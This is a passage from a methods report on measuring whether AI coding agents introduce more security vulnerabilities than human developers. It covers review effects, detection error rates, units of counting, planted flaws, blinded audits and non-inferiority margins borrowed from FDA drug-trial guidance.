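Suppose 12% of the agent's drafts and 10% of the developers' drafts contain a vulnerability. If reviewers catch half of the agent's vulnerable drafts and 40% of the developers', 6% of each group's drafts are still vulnerable after review. If reviewers catch only 30% of the agent's, 8.4% of its drafts are still vulnerable, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 2.4. So an organisation cannot assume that review will narrow the gap between the agent and the developers.

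Reviewers do seem to treat the two kinds of work differently. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used AIDev to compare security-related PRs by agents with 634 security-related PRs by humans in the same repositories. These PRs fixed vulnerabilities, added login features or otherwise dealt with security. The share of closed PRs that maintainers merged was:

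| | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Other | 77.3% | 83.5% |

Security-related PRs were merged less often than other PRs, by 15.8 percentage points when an agent wrote them and 4.3 points when a human did. Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are especially strict with agents' security work.

PR size probably explains some of the gap, because the agents' security PRs were much larger than their other PRs. When the researchers grouped agent PRs by description length, the gap between security and other work disappeared for short and medium descriptions and fell to 6.8 points for long ones. They made this check only for agents, so it is unclear how much of the difference between agents and humans would remain among PRs of similar size. The agents also varied widely, with maintainers merging 86.6% of OpenAI Codex's security PRs,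 more than the human figure, and 49.6% of GitHub Copilot's. A low merge rate may mean that reviewers are strict or that the code is bad, and it does not measure how many vulnerabilities got through.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared the review of 9,616 agent PRs and 5,574 human PRs from the same repositories, including PRs unrelated to security. People visibly took part in reviewing similar shares of the two groups, 30.1% of agent PRs and 30.8% of human PRs, but the form of their involvement differed. Among PRs that received any review, 8.1% of agent PRs and 25.2% of human PRs were reviewed only by humans. Instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, made up 25.9% of people's comments on agent PRs and 1.6% of those on human PRs.

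AI tools were also the only reviewers of 52.9% of the human PRs that received any review. "Human plus review" in these projects therefore often means a human author and an AI reviewer. Duma and colleagues point out that maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so there could have been more human review than they counted. They also did not measure how well anyone reviewed the code. Neither paper can be used to estimate k for agents or humans.

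A study can measure the effect of review directly by searching each change for vulnerabilities at submission and again at merge. The vulnerability rate at merge determines whether the agent's process is non-inferior, and comparing it with the rate at submission shows how much the organisation depends on its reviewers. As with unfinished tasks, a change that reviewers reject and a developer redoes still counts in the agent's group.

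Reviewers should know who wrote each change if they would know in normal work. Hiding the author would isolate the quality of the drafts, but it would also remove any extra care, or carelessness, with which reviewers treat agents' changes. Reviewers' workload should also be realistic. If the organisation expects an agent to double the number of changes and won't add reviewers, a trial that gives reviewers only a few extra changes a week will probably make review look more effective than it will be in practice.

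### Fixing the comparator in advance

Published comparisons omit much of this detail, and without it a reader cannot tell what "no worse than humans" means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, is a useful starting point. Under it, researchers should report the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions, and any important differences from the AI's test. Those without a human baseline have to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

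Before the first task, researchers should also record the AI tools that each side may use, the wording of the tasks, the review rules, and the shares of the work they expect to be done by employees, done by contractors or left undone. They should fix these details in advance for the same reason that they fix the margin. In the example with 80 completed changes, moving 20 from employees to contractors would raise the human rate from 5.5% to 6.5%. Someone who chose the split after seeing the results could therefore give the agent an extra percentage point without changing the margin.

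## Choosing the endpoint and making sure a difference would show

Once researchers have fixed the comparator, they choose the endpoint, which is the outcome that decides the study. Its definition includes how they detect the outcome and the unit they count it in. With a poor endpoint, a much worse agent can look about as safe as the developers and pass. This can happen if the detection method misses most vulnerabilities or if everyone does equally badly on the chosen tasks.

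### Ways of detecting vulnerabilities

Researchers have six main methods to choose from, two of which this report has not yet defined. An exploit test is a program that tries to trigger a particular flaw. Fuzzing runs software on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and records any crashes.

| Method | What it tends to miss | What it wrongly flags | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern matching | Flaws written in an unexpected way, missing checks | Dummy passwords, test code | Almost nothing |
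| Static analysis | Missing checks, design flaws | Code that another part of the program makes safe | Little to run, but hours to check the warnings |
| Exploit test | Every flaw except the one it targets | Very little | Someone has to write one for each flaw |
| Fuzzing | Flaws that cause no crash, code the inputs never reach | Crashes that no attacker could exploit | Set-up work and computing time for each program |
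| Expert audit | Subtle flaws, especially in large changes | Flaws that turn out not to be exploitable | Often an hour or more per change |
| Later CVEs | Flaws that nobody has found or reported, most private software | Very little | Little money, but years of waiting |

Static analysis is practical to run on thousands of changes. Its main weakness, according to *SPLASH* (2026), is that a missing check often leaves nothing for a rule to match. A scanner can find a database command built from a user's text, but it may not flag code that never checks whether the user is allowed to delete a record.

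Scanners can miss a whole category of flaw. *SecDrift* (2026) scanned AI-written programs with two tools, Bandit and Semgrep, which found nothing in six categories of weakness. Two members of the research team then read 90 programs from those categories and concluded that finding nothing did not always mean the code was safe. The scanners had blind spots, especially for weak cryptography and for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser.

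*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) provides unusually useful error rates for scanners because its reviewers checked both the code that the scanners flagged and the code that they passed. The reviewers read 1,080 Python samples by GPT-4o, an old model, looked in each for the one weakness its task was designed to test, and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, flagged only 34% of the vulnerable samples, and 67% of its flags were correct. Semgrep flagged 54% of the vulnerable samples, and 52% of its flags were correct. Semgrep flagged 40% of all samples, which is close to the true share, but only because its false alarms roughly offset the vulnerabilities it missed.

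Other studies report very different error rates. A manual audit of AI-generated projects in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) confirmed 82% of CodeQL's warnings and 74% of Semgrep's. When Chen and colleagues checked 120 programs that Semgrep had flagged, they judged only 11.4% vulnerable and another 39.0% "risky", meaning dangerous under certain conditions. *Memoir* (2026) cites studies in which false-positive rates on real projects often exceed 50%. In *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools*, Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024) found that scanners tested on synthetic Java code raised few false alarms but missed most types of vulnerability.

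Researchers therefore can't safely borrow an error rate from another study. Good figures for real software are also scarce. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysers, found that nearly all the developers had evaluated their tools on custom benchmarks, and that only 11.8% of the tools were claimed to have found even one exploitable vulnerability.

Exploit tests raise few false alarms because they demonstrate the flaw, but they can miss a different flaw that an agent introduces. Chen and colleagues added Semgrep to their exploit tests for this reason. Fuzzing can find flaws that nobody anticipated, but it works best for memory errors that crash a program. It would rarely reveal that a website shows one customer another customer's invoices.

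Later CVEs are a poor endpoint for new code because older code has had longer to accumulate them. Suppose people find and report 20% of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, and 10% of both human and agent changes are vulnerable. About 4.9% of human changes from three years ago would have a reported vulnerability, compared with 2% of agent changes from last year. The agent would look more than twice as safe only because its code is newer.

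An expert audit can cover missing checks and design flaws, but it is slow. The hand audit in *Lost at C* took more than an hour of work per program. Ordinary code review is not a substitute. Sakib and colleagues found that human and automated review had missed 81.1% of the genuine passwords and keys leaked in agent pull requests.

It makes sense to combine ways of finding vulnerabilities. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared several methods on one Java application, and each found vulnerabilities that the others missed. But adding scanners adds false alarms. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), 98.3% of the safe cases in a benchmark were flagged by at least one scanner. Language-model agents that reviewed the warnings cut this to 6.3% in one setup. Such agents could save auditors a lot of time, but researchers would have to check how many real vulnerabilities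 the agents discard.

### Lines, changes or tasks

The unit of counting can reverse the result. Suppose developers and an agent each do 100 tasks, with at most one vulnerability per task. The agent writes more code and splits every task into two pull requests. It could then have more vulnerabilities per task than the developers but fewer per pull request or per line of code.

| | Developers | Agent |
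|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Pull requests | 100 | 200 |
| Lines added | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Vulnerabilities | 10 | 15 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Pull requests with a vulnerability | 10% | 7.5% |
| Tasks with a vulnerability | 10% | 15% |

The agent does better per line and per pull request, but leaves vulnerabilities in 50% more tasks. The organisation wanted 100 tasks done and had no use for the extra 15,000 lines, so the task is the right unit. A pull request is an acceptable substitute only if both sides submit one for each task.

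Counting flaws per line can also be unfair to AI. The models that Improta and colleagues tested wrote functions about half as long as the human versions. If the user faces the same number of flaws in half as many lines, the model's rate per line is twice as high.

The share of tasks with at least one vulnerability doesn't show when a task has several, so researchers should also report the total number of vulnerabilities per 100 tasks as a secondary result. An agent that does more tasks than the developers can also add more vulnerabilities overall, even at the same rate per task, so researchers should consider task volume when setting the margin.

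### Which vulnerabilities count

Researchers could count every confirmed vulnerability, only the severe ones, or a weighted total. Suppose that over 100 tasks the developers introduce 10 minor vulnerabilities and 1 critical one, and the agent introduces 4 minor and 2 critical. If a critical vulnerability counts as 5 minor ones, the developers score 15 and the agent 14, so the agent looks slightly safer. If it counts as 10, the developers score 20 and the agent 24. No weight is obviously correct, so researchers who chose it after seeing the results could make either side look safer.

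Counting only the most severe flaws avoids the weights but can narrow the study more than the researchers intend. In Sakib and colleagues' data, 99.6% of the critical security smells were passwords or keys written into the code. Counting only critical smells in that data would almost entirely measure leaked credentials, while counting all smells would mostly measure problems in the software supply chain.

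A study also needs a written rule for distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses that are probably harmless. Of the flagged programs that Chen and colleagues checked, 11.4% would count as vulnerable under a strict definition and 50.4% under one that included risky code.

A reasonable main endpoint is the share of tasks with at least one new vulnerability that auditors confirm is exploitable in the software's normal setting. Critical vulnerabilities will usually be too rare for a separate non-inferiority test, but the researchers should still say in advance how many would stop the organisation from adopting the agent, and describe each one they find.

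### Code that does not work

Code that does nothing has few vulnerabilities, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example of useless code that would pass every security test. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) re-examined methods meant to make models write safer code and found that 37% to 60% of their output did not work. CodeQL had rated 98.5% of one method's code as secure, but when the researchers combined several scanners with functional tests, only 15.5% was both secure and working.

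Many benchmarks report the share of tasks for which the code is both correct and secure. This is a good measure of useful output but a bad endpoint for a non-inferiority study, because an agent can make up for poor security by completing more tasks. Suppose an agent produces working code in 90 of 100 tasks, with vulnerabilities in 18 of them, while developers produce working code in 75, with vulnerabilities in 4. The agent scores 72% and the developers 71%, but the agent has introduced more than four times as many vulnerable changes.

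Another option is to look only at code that passes its functional tests and calculate the share with a vulnerability. This introduces bias if the two sides pass different tasks. An agent that finishes only easy tasks will look safer than it is, but the bias can also go the other way. Suppose that, whoever writes the code, 50 login tasks each carry a 20% risk of a vulnerability and 50 display tasks each carry a 2% risk. The agent finishes everything and has a rate of 11%. The developers finish all the display tasks but only 10 login tasks before running out of time, so their rate is 5%. The agent looks 6 percentage points worse only because it finished more login tasks.

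Scoring only working code could easily bias a real experiment. On the Gmail task in Mousavi and colleagues' study, twice as many developers got working code with Copilot as without it. Those who succeeded without Copilot were probably stronger programmers than average, so this scoring would have set a harder standard for the AI.

Comparing only the tasks that both sides complete would remove this bias, but it would leave out the hard tasks, where security may matter most. A study can avoid both problems by having developers finish any task the agent cannot. If the developers also get enough time to finish their own tasks, the auditors can examine working code for every task.

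### How detection errors shrink the difference

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of vulnerable tasks that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of safe tasks that it leaves unflagged. If the true vulnerability rate is p, the share of tasks that the detector flags is:

Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The left-hand term is the real vulnerabilities found and the right-hand term is the false alarms. Rearranging gives:

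(1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

If Se and Sp are the same for the agent and the developers, the constant 1 − Sp disappears when we subtract one rate from the other. The observed difference is then:

(Se + Sp − 1)(p_A − p_H)

Suppose the agent's true rate is 10%, the developers' is 5%, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95. The detector flags 8.5% of the agent's tasks (4% correctly and 4.5% falsely) and 6.75% of the developers' (2% correctly and 4.75% falsely). The measured difference is therefore 1.75 percentage points, while the true difference is 5.

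With a margin of 2 points, the agent could pass even though its true rate is twice the developers'. The upper limit of the interval would fall just below 2 points only with around 100,000 tasks on each side, but studies of public repositories can reach that size. With a margin of 3 points, 5,000 tasks on each side would be enough for the agent to pass more often than not.

Published figures suggest that the shrinkage can be worse than in this example. The specificities for CodeQL and Semgrep below are calculated from Firouzi and Ghafari's results. They are approximate because the paper's overall agreement rates do not quite match its other figures.

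| Scanner and code | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of the true difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, AI-written Python (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 0.34 | 0.89 | 23% |
| Semgrep, AI-written Python (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 0.54 | 0.68 | 22% |
| SonarQube, benchmark cases (*Sifting the Noise*) | 0.96 | 0.05 | 1% |

SonarQube flagged 96% of the vulnerable cases but also 95% of the safe ones, so a study that relied on its unchecked warnings would find almost no difference between any two groups.

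If the researchers know Se and Sp, they can shrink the margin by the same factor. In the example, they would compare the interval with 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points, and the agent would fail. But with the smaller margin, showing non-inferiority for an agent that really matches the developers at 5% would take about 11 times as many tasks as with a perfect detector.

Checking every warning by hand is a better use of money, especially when the margin is based on the ratio of the two rates. The unchecked warnings give a ratio of 8.5 to 6.75, or 1.26, when the true ratio is 2. If auditors remove all the false alarms, the rates become 4% and 2% and the ratio is correct, even though the scanner misses 60% of the vulnerable tasks. The difference between the rates is still too small, at 2 percentage points instead of 5.

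To correct the difference as well, auditors have to examine a random sample of the tasks without warnings. Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks and the scanner flags 85, of which auditors confirm 40. They then audit 200 of the other 915 and find vulnerabilities in 13, or 6.5%. That suggests the scanner missed about 59 vulnerable tasks, for a total of about 99, close to the true 100. The estimate is still uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so a real study would need a larger audit. The researchers should do the same for the developers' tasks and include the audit's uncertainty in the final interval.

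### When the detector works differently on agent code

The formula assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rate on agent and human code. If the rates differ, the observed difference can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

Specificity matters most because most tasks are safe. Suppose the true rates are again 10% for the agent and 5% for the developers, and sensitivity is 0.40 for both, but specificity is 0.98 on agent code and 0.95 on human code. The scanner flags 5.8% of the agent's tasks and 6.75% of the developers', so the agent looks almost a percentage point safer even though its true rate is twice as high. Checking the warnings by hand would remove the false positives but would not correct a difference in sensitivity. If a scanner found 30% of the agent's vulnerable tasks and 60% of the developers', both groups would show a confirmed rate of 3%.

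Two studies give good reason to expect such differences. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reviewed 500 false alarms in Java code and traced them to five groups of causes in how the code was written. Code that uses those constructions more often will trigger more false alarms. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written code is more uniform than human code and has a recognisable style, and they warn that existing quality tools were calibrated on human code.

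An agent may also have used the scanner that measures the endpoint while it worked. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), four Claude models repaired their own programs. The number of scanner findings fell by 42% when the models received a language model's review of the code, and by 57% when they also received the findings of CodeQL and Bandit. But Surikov measured the improvement with CodeQL and Bandit, so it may partly reflect the removal of flaws that those tools can detect, while other flaws remained. If an agent or the developers normally run a scanner, they should keep doing so in the study, but the researchers should not rely on that scanner for the endpoint.

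Comparing precision, the share of warnings that are correct, cannot show whether a detector performs differently on the two groups. In the original example, the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, but 47% of its warnings about the agent's tasks are correct, compared with 30% for the developers' tasks, because the agent's tasks contain more real vulnerabilities. Researchers need to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group by auditing both flagged and unflagged tasks.

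### Whether the study could have found a difference

Even a perfect detector would not guarantee assay sensitivity, which means that an agent that was worse by the margin would have looked worse in the study.

Under the international guidance in the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), drug researchers support a claim of assay sensitivity by showing that similar past trials regularly detected differences and that nothing in the conduct of the new trial hid one. Nobody has shown over a series of studies that a particular design reliably separates safer coding agents from less safe ones, so a new study has to provide its own evidence that it could detect a difference.

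The choice of tasks can also hide a difference. Trivial tasks cannot show whether an agent writes secure code, just as a drug trial cannot show whether the drug works if the patients would have recovered anyway.

Suppose 20% of an organisation's tasks are of medium difficulty, and on these the agent introduces a vulnerability 50% of the time and developers 25%. The other tasks are either so easy that neither introduces one or so hard that both always do. The overall difference is then 20% of 25 percentage points, or 5 points. If only 5% of the tasks in the study are of medium difficulty, the difference falls to 1.25 points, and the agent would be declared non-inferior in a large study with a 3-point margin.

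This result would be correct if only 5% of the organisation's real work were of medium difficulty, because the agent would then add few vulnerabilities, but wrong if the researchers had filled the study with toy exercises. They should sample tasks from real work and pilot them with developers who will not take part in the main study. If the developers write secure code for nearly every pilot task, or insecure code for nearly every one, the researchers can include more tasks of medium difficulty and weight the results to match the mix of difficulty in the real work.

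An unusual vulnerability rate among the human developers is another warning sign. The FDA notes that an unusually high or low cure rate with the standard drug can mean that a trial differed in an important way from earlier ones. If past audits found vulnerabilities in about 10% of the developers' tasks and the study finds them in 1%, the researchers should suspect a problem with the tasks or the detection method before concluding that the developers wrote more secure code.

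Some faults make non-inferiority harder to show, such as random variation, which widens the interval. Surikov repeated each task ten times and found that, on average, about 81% of a task's runs reached its most common verdict. A study with only one run per task would include all of this variation, but it would not be biased towards finding the agent and the developers alike.

### Planted flaws

Researchers can test how well auditors detect flaws by adding known vulnerabilities to copies of finished changes and mixing these copies with the other changes under audit. If auditors find 40 of 100 planted flaws, their sensitivity is about 40%, with a 95% interval from roughly 30% to 50%. The copies must never reach the live software.

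*Automated Software Testing Starting from Static Analysis* (2023) proposes a similar method for estimating how many vulnerabilities scanners miss, a question it describes as seldom studied. It also warns that many missed vulnerabilities come from mistakes in a program's design or specification, which are harder to plant than a bad line of code. Sensitivity measured on planted flaws may therefore overstate how well scanners detect real ones.

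Real vulnerabilities with a known history, such as those in SecureVibeBench, make a more realistic test. Researchers could give auditors both the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code to estimate how many flaws the auditors miss and how often they raise false alarms. The code should come from little-known projects so that auditors do not recognise the vulnerabilities.

Planted flaws can also create a group that is worse by a known amount. Suppose the developers' true rate is 5%, and researchers add a vulnerability to a random 5% of copies of their changes. Some of these already had one, so the rate in the copies rises to 9.75%, a true gap of 4.75 points. If the detector shows a gap of 1.7 points, it is detecting only about 35% of the true difference. This directly measures how much detection errors shrink the gap, at least for the kinds of flaw the researchers planted. No auditor should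 see both the original and the altered copy of a change.

Planted flaws test only detection, so they cannot show whether the tasks were too easy or whether developers in the comparator group used the agent.

### Groups that should differ

A positive control is a group that the researchers already know to be worse. If the study fails to find it worse, they cannot trust a finding that the new coding agent is no worse. The FDA likewise recommends that a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include "an active control treatment that does cause the adverse event".

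For coding agents, the obvious positive control is a weaker agent doing the same tasks. Surikov's results suggest Claude Haiku 4.5 as a candidate. On 26 tasks designed to invite security mistakes, it averaged 2.03 scanner findings per program, compared with 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.8. No findings appeared in 31% of Haiku's first drafts, compared with 54% of Opus's. Older models are not always weaker, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.09 findings and its successor, Sonnet 5, averaged 1.44. Researchers therefore need a pilot with the study's own tasks and endpoint to check that the control agent is weaker. They should run that agent on copies of the software so that nobody deploys its code.

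Instructions can also create a known difference, as they did in the Bonn experiment with freelancers. A study of coding agents could have three groups:

- the agent, with its usual instructions
- developers with their usual instructions
- developers told to pay particular attention to security

Comparing the two groups of developers tests whether the study can detect a difference, and comparing the agent with the developers given their usual instructions determines whether the agent passes. The design is similar to a three-arm drug trial, in which patients receive the new drug, the standard drug or a placebo. The FDA notes that the placebo group can be smaller than the other two, and the extra group of developers could be smaller for the same reason.

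If finding developers for a third group is too expensive, a cheaper option is to give the agent's tasks to a second copy of the agent, adding a security paragraph like the one that reduced scanner findings in Andročec's test. This tests the tasks and the detector, but not the developers' working conditions.

The known difference should be about as large as the margin, because a study that can detect the 44-point effect of telling freelancers to store passwords securely may still miss a difference of 3 points. If the only available control is worse than the developers by much more than the margin, the researchers can dilute it. For example, mixing one task from a control that is 24 points worse with seven from the developers gives a group that is 3 points worse. The researchers should also state in advance that they will call the study inconclusive if it fails to detect the known difference.

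No published comparison of coding agents and developers appears to have included a group known to be worse, although Chen and colleagues checked their exploit tests on code known to be vulnerable and code known to be safe.

### Blinded auditors

Auditors who know that an agent wrote a change may search it harder or trust it too much. Developers usually know whether they are working with an agent, so a coding study cannot be fully blinded. The FDA points out that when patients and doctors know who received which treatment, someone who does not know can still assess the outcome, and it advises researchers always to consider this. *Lost at C* and Barrak and colleagues' study both used blinded auditors. This blinding applies only to the auditors who measure the outcome, not to the reviewers who approve changes.

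Auditors can still recognize an agent's code after the author's name is removed, because agents leave other traces. Researchers should also delete commit messages and pull request descriptions, run the same formatting tool on all the code, and remove comments that the auditors do not need. Some differences in style will remain, so researchers should ask auditors to guess who wrote each change. If the guesses are right 90% of the time, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should say so in their report.

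Blinded assessors can still make errors that affect both groups equally. The FDA warns that assessors who know that every patient is receiving a potentially active drug may read doubtful results as normal, which makes the groups look more alike. Similarly, auditors who expect competent code from everyone may dismiss borderline flaws on both sides. Telling them that some changes contain planted flaws, but not which ones or how many, gives them a reason to keep looking.

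At least two auditors should independently examine the same sample of changes. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers did this for 108 samples and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They looked for one named weakness in each short program, so auditors who search a whole pull request for any vulnerability will probably agree less often. High agreement also doesn't prove the auditors are right, because two people with similar training can miss the same flaw.

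## Setting the margin

Most of the examples so far have used an invented margin of 3 percentage points, but a real study needs a reason for its margin. Drug researchers have a well-developed method for setting one, but it starts from the standard drug's effect compared with a placebo, and secure coding has no obvious equivalent of a placebo.

### How the FDA derives a margin

Reteplase dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. An older drug, streptokinase, already saved lives in the same way, so giving some patients a placebo would have been unethical. A trial called INJECT therefore compared the two drugs directly. The FDA uses the case to show how to derive a margin:

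1. Pool the earlier trials that compared streptokinase with a placebo. Streptokinase had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower limit of the 95% interval was 2.1.
2. Take the lower limit, 2.1, as M1, the whole effect that streptokinase is assumed to have in the new trial.
3. Decide how much of that effect the new drug may lose. The answer here was no more than half, so M2 was 1.05 points.
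4. Run the new trial and check that it rules out a death rate 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase.

Reteplase passed the non-inferiority test. The American College of Cardiology's *International Joint Efficacy Comparison of Thrombolytics* (2010) reports a 90% interval for the difference from 1.74 points lower with reteplase to 0.73 points higher. By a rough calculation, the upper limit of the stricter 95% interval is about 0.97, which is also below the margin.

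M1 is estimated from data, while M2 is a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. If reteplase lost the full 2.1 points, it might be no better than a placebo, so M2 cannot be larger than M1. The FDA is strict about M1 but may accept a result that narrowly misses M2, such as when a drug is shown to keep 48% of the old effect instead of 50%. It also acknowledges that trials often require keeping only half of the effect because a stricter margin would make them impractically large.

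These four steps are the fixed-margin method. In the alternative, the synthesis method, researchers fix only the share of the old effect that the new drug must keep, then combine the old and new data in a single calculation. The two methods add up uncertainty differently. If SE_H is the standard error of the historical effect and SE_N that of the new comparison, the standard error of the new drug's effect against a placebo is:

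- Fixed-margin method: SE_H + SE_N
- Synthesis method: √(SE_H² + SE_N²)

The first is always larger, so the fixed-margin method is more cautious. The published limits for reteplase imply standard errors of about 0.26 and 0.75 points. Deaths in INJECT were about 0.5 points lower with reteplase than with streptokinase, so the best estimate of reteplase's effect against a placebo is 2.6 + 0.5, or 3.1 points. At the 95% level, the effect is at least 1.1 points by the fixed-margin method and at least 1.6 by the synthesis method. The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for M1 and accepts the synthesis method for M2.

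### When the old effect has changed

Both methods depend on the constancy assumption, that the standard drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Suppose hospital care had improved so much that streptokinase now saved only 1 patient in 100. Reteplase could then save nobody and still be only 1 percentage point worse than streptokinase, within the margin of 1.05. The FDA saw death rates fall in the placebo groups of successive streptokinase trials, so it later switched to relative margins for these drugs.

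Such declines may be common. In *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, Duro, Julious and Ren (2022) examined 236 reviews that each pooled several placebo-controlled trials, and estimated that the latest trial typically found an effect 12% smaller than the earlier trials combined. This figure is only a rough guide, because the 95% interval runs from 24% smaller to 1% larger and their model adjusts separately for the passage of time. Julious (2011), in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, calls the problem "placebo creep".

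In *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, Wangge, Klungel and colleagues (2010) reviewed 232 drug trials and found that only 9 discussed constancy.

### Looking for a placebo in secure coding

A patient who takes a placebo still has the disease, but the closest equivalent in software, writing no code, introduces no vulnerabilities. Against that baseline, developers have no protective effect for an agent to preserve, so M1 does not exist.

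Careless development is a more promising candidate. Developers with security instructions and careful reviewers presumably introduce fewer vulnerabilities than developers with neither. That difference could serve as M1, and an agent would pass if it preserved at least half of the gap.

In one estimate, from the Bonn experiment with freelancers, telling developers to store passwords securely cut the share of insecure first submissions by 44 percentage points (95% interval about 17 to 70), to 38%. Under the fixed-margin method, M1 would be 17 points, the lower end of that interval, and M2 would be half of M1, or about 9. An agent could then store passwords insecurely in nearly 47% of tasks and still count as non-inferior to developers told to store them securely.

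Few organisations would accept that result, and the evidence behind it is thin. It comes from 43 people doing one task, and the only difference in care was whether they received a security instruction. The gap may also have changed. In Jost and colleagues' recent experiment, developers without AI got password storage wrong about half as often as the freelancers who had no security instruction. The tasks differed, so this comparison can't establish a trend, but it gives no reason to assume the gap is constant.

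The FDA sometimes allows a margin when no placebo trials exist. Researchers need a good estimate of what happens without treatment, a cure rate for the standard drug, preferably from several settings, and comparable patients. The gap between the treated and untreated rates also has to be large. A margin is possible if 10% to 20% of patients recover untreated and 70% to 80% recover with the drug. If the rates are 40% and 55%, the FDA considers a 15-point margin unreasonable, because a different definition of the disease could explain the whole gap.

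Definitions matter at least as much in code security. Among the programs that Chen and colleagues checked, switching from a strict to a loose definition of "vulnerable" raised the vulnerable share by 39 percentage points, nearly as much as the freelancers' gap.

Researchers who want an M1 should measure it within their own study, by having some developers work on copies of the software without security instructions or review, so that they don't need the constancy assumption. But even a well-measured M1 would only help show that the agent is safer than careless developers. The organisation would still have to decide how many extra vulnerabilities it could accept.

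### Limits on harm need no placebo effect

In 2008, the FDA directly limited the extra harm allowed from new diabetes drugs, with a maximum risk ratio of 1.8 before approval and usually 1.3 in the end. If 5% of the control group has a heart attack or stroke, these limits correspond to rates of 9% and 6.5% on the new drug. The calculation uses only the groups being compared, so it requires no estimate of the control treatment's benefit (M1) and no assumption that this benefit has stayed constant since earlier trials.

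The control group still affects what the ratio means. The FDA allowed companies to pool trials against a placebo with trials against other drugs. A ratio of 1.3 means that the drug raises the risk by 30% if the control is a placebo, but if the control is a harmful drug, it means 30% more than an already raised risk. Developers are like the harmful drug because their own code has flaws, which is another reason to put an absolute ceiling on the agent's rate.

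The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the limits because none of the trials completed under the old guidance had found a higher risk of the heart problems in question, and some had found a lower one. The FDA's advisers preferred to base later trials on warning signs for a particular drug rather than on one rule for all drugs. The replacement guidance calls for a minimum amount of safety data, including at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, and sets no limit on the risk ratio. In May 2026 the FDA still listed it as a draft.

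The FDA dropped the limits because the trials had been reassuring, not because the method had failed. Under the replacement, the FDA still expects that some companies will need to collect enough cases of harm to rule out a meaningful risk. Coding agents have no comparable record of reassuring trials.

An organisation could also borrow the two-stage approach. It might require a ratio below 1.8 before using an agent on internal tools, and below 1.3 before using it on software that customers depend on. It would need to justify these numbers for security, since the FDA chose them for heart attacks and strokes.

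### Absolute and relative margins

An absolute margin limits the difference between the agent's and the developers' vulnerability rates, and a relative margin limits the ratio of those rates. The same margin can be strict or lenient depending on how often developers introduce vulnerabilities.

| Developers' rate | Increase allowed by a 10% relative margin | Ratio allowed by a 3-point absolute margin |
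|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1 point | 1.3 |
| 20% | 2 points | 1.15 |
| 40% | 4 points | 1.08 |

A relative margin allows the most extra vulnerabilities where developers are already worst. With a relative margin of 10%, an agent may add up to 40 vulnerable tasks per 1,000 if the developers' rate is 40%, but only 5 per 1,000 if it is 5%. An absolute margin can be too lenient when the developers' rate is low. If researchers choose a margin of 3 percentage points because they expect a develop rate of 10%, and the rate turns out to be 1%, an agent with nearly four times the developers' rate could pass.

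The FDA moved to relative margins for clot-dissolving drugs because the ratio of death rates had stayed steadier than the difference as care improved. A later drug, tenecteplase, was tested against the standard treatment, alteplase, which cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the placebo risk. Keeping half of that benefit meant a risk of no more than 0.89 times the placebo risk, so the margin for the ratio of tenecteplase risk to alteplase risk was 0.89/0.78, or 1.14. The trial's upper confidence limit for that ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

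For coding agents, it seems best to set both an absolute margin and a ratio margin and require the agent to meet both. With an absolute margin of 3 points and a ratio of 1.3, the two agree when the developers' rate is 10%. At 5%, the ratio is stricter and allows an increase of 1.5 points. At 40%, the ratio alone would allow 12 points, but the absolute margin caps the increase at 3. Requiring both margins can't make it easier for a bad agent to pass, but it does make the study larger when the developers' rate is low, since halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

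### The 10% margin borrowed from medicine

*Lost at C* uses a relative margin of 10%, and according to the medical work it cites for that margin, the choice of margin includes a value judgement that "can only be made subjectively". *Lost at C* also notes that organisations facing different threats may choose different margins.

The FDA says that antibiotic trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points, but medicine has no general 10% rule that software could adopt. Such margins are possible because antibiotics often have very large effects. If an antibiotic raises the cure rate from 20% to 70%, a loss of 10 points still leaves four-fifths of the benefit. A 10-point margin would let an agent triple a vulnerability rate of 5%. *Lost at C* uses a relative margin of 10%, which would allow an increase of only half a point at that rate, but the antibiotic reasoning doesn't support that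 margin either.

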